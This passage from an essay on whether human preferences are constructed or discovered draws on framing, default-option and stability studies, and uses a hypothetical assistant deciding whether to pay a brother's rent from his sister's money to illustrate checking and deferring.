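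If he was right, a learner can't assume that one of the answers reveals a true preference, because there may not be one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that asking people for their preferences helps to form them. It cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the figures are equivalent.

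Default options raise the same doubt. People are much more likely to be organ donors in countries that register everyone who doesn't object. *Nudging to donate organs* considers the idea that people take the default as expert advice. They may have had no preference of their own and gone along with the recommendation, or they may have wanted all along to do whatever the experts recommend. The register would look the same in either case, though only in the second did people have a preference to discover.

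There is still something for a learner to learn, because people's answers change with the question mostly when the options are about equally appealing. Nobody who would choose a 90% chance of €10 over a 20% chance of €45 would also choose a 20% chance of €10 over a 90% chance of €10. In the kidney study, too, people hardly ever changed their answer when one patient had a clear advantage.

People can also form a new preference from lasting values. A woman who has never thought about care homes for her father has no preference between two homes until she compares them. But she may have cared about his independence for years, and a learner that knows this can predict some of what she will decide. Kanwal and Tran themselves describe preferences as layered, ranging from passing wants to fairly lasting values.

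The evidence supports scepticism about many particular preferences more than about everything people care about. A sceptic can argue that people make up their values in the same way as preferences, and point to Strandberg's participants, who defended political opinions that the researchers had given them. But those were mostly weak opinions, and much of the change had faded a week later. People's overall scores for risk-taking also changed little in six months.

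Choices can also be stable when the conditions stay the same. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, people chose between combinations of milkshakes in a laboratory, always by the same procedure and in a single session. Their preferences stayed stable and matched the bids they made. However, the experiment was designed to remove most of the influences that Slovic studied, and a sceptic would expect people to construct the same preference each time if their surroundings didn't change.

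A learner can check whether a preference is constructed by asking about it in more than one way. If the sister says she would give her brother €300 for rent, but also says that his rent isn't her responsibility, she may not have made up her mind. The assistant could then tell her about his message instead of acting on it, and let her decide this one request without treating her answer as a general rule.

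Holding back is sensible when a decision can wait, but its main weakness is that waiting may itself decide the matter. When the men on the river asked Huck about the man on his raft, saying nothing would probably have given Jim away. If the brother has to pay his landlord by Friday, an assistant that is still waiting on Saturday has in effect refused him the money. The assistant could choose whichever option is easier to undo, but it would need to know whether his sister would find it harder to recover €300 or his trust.
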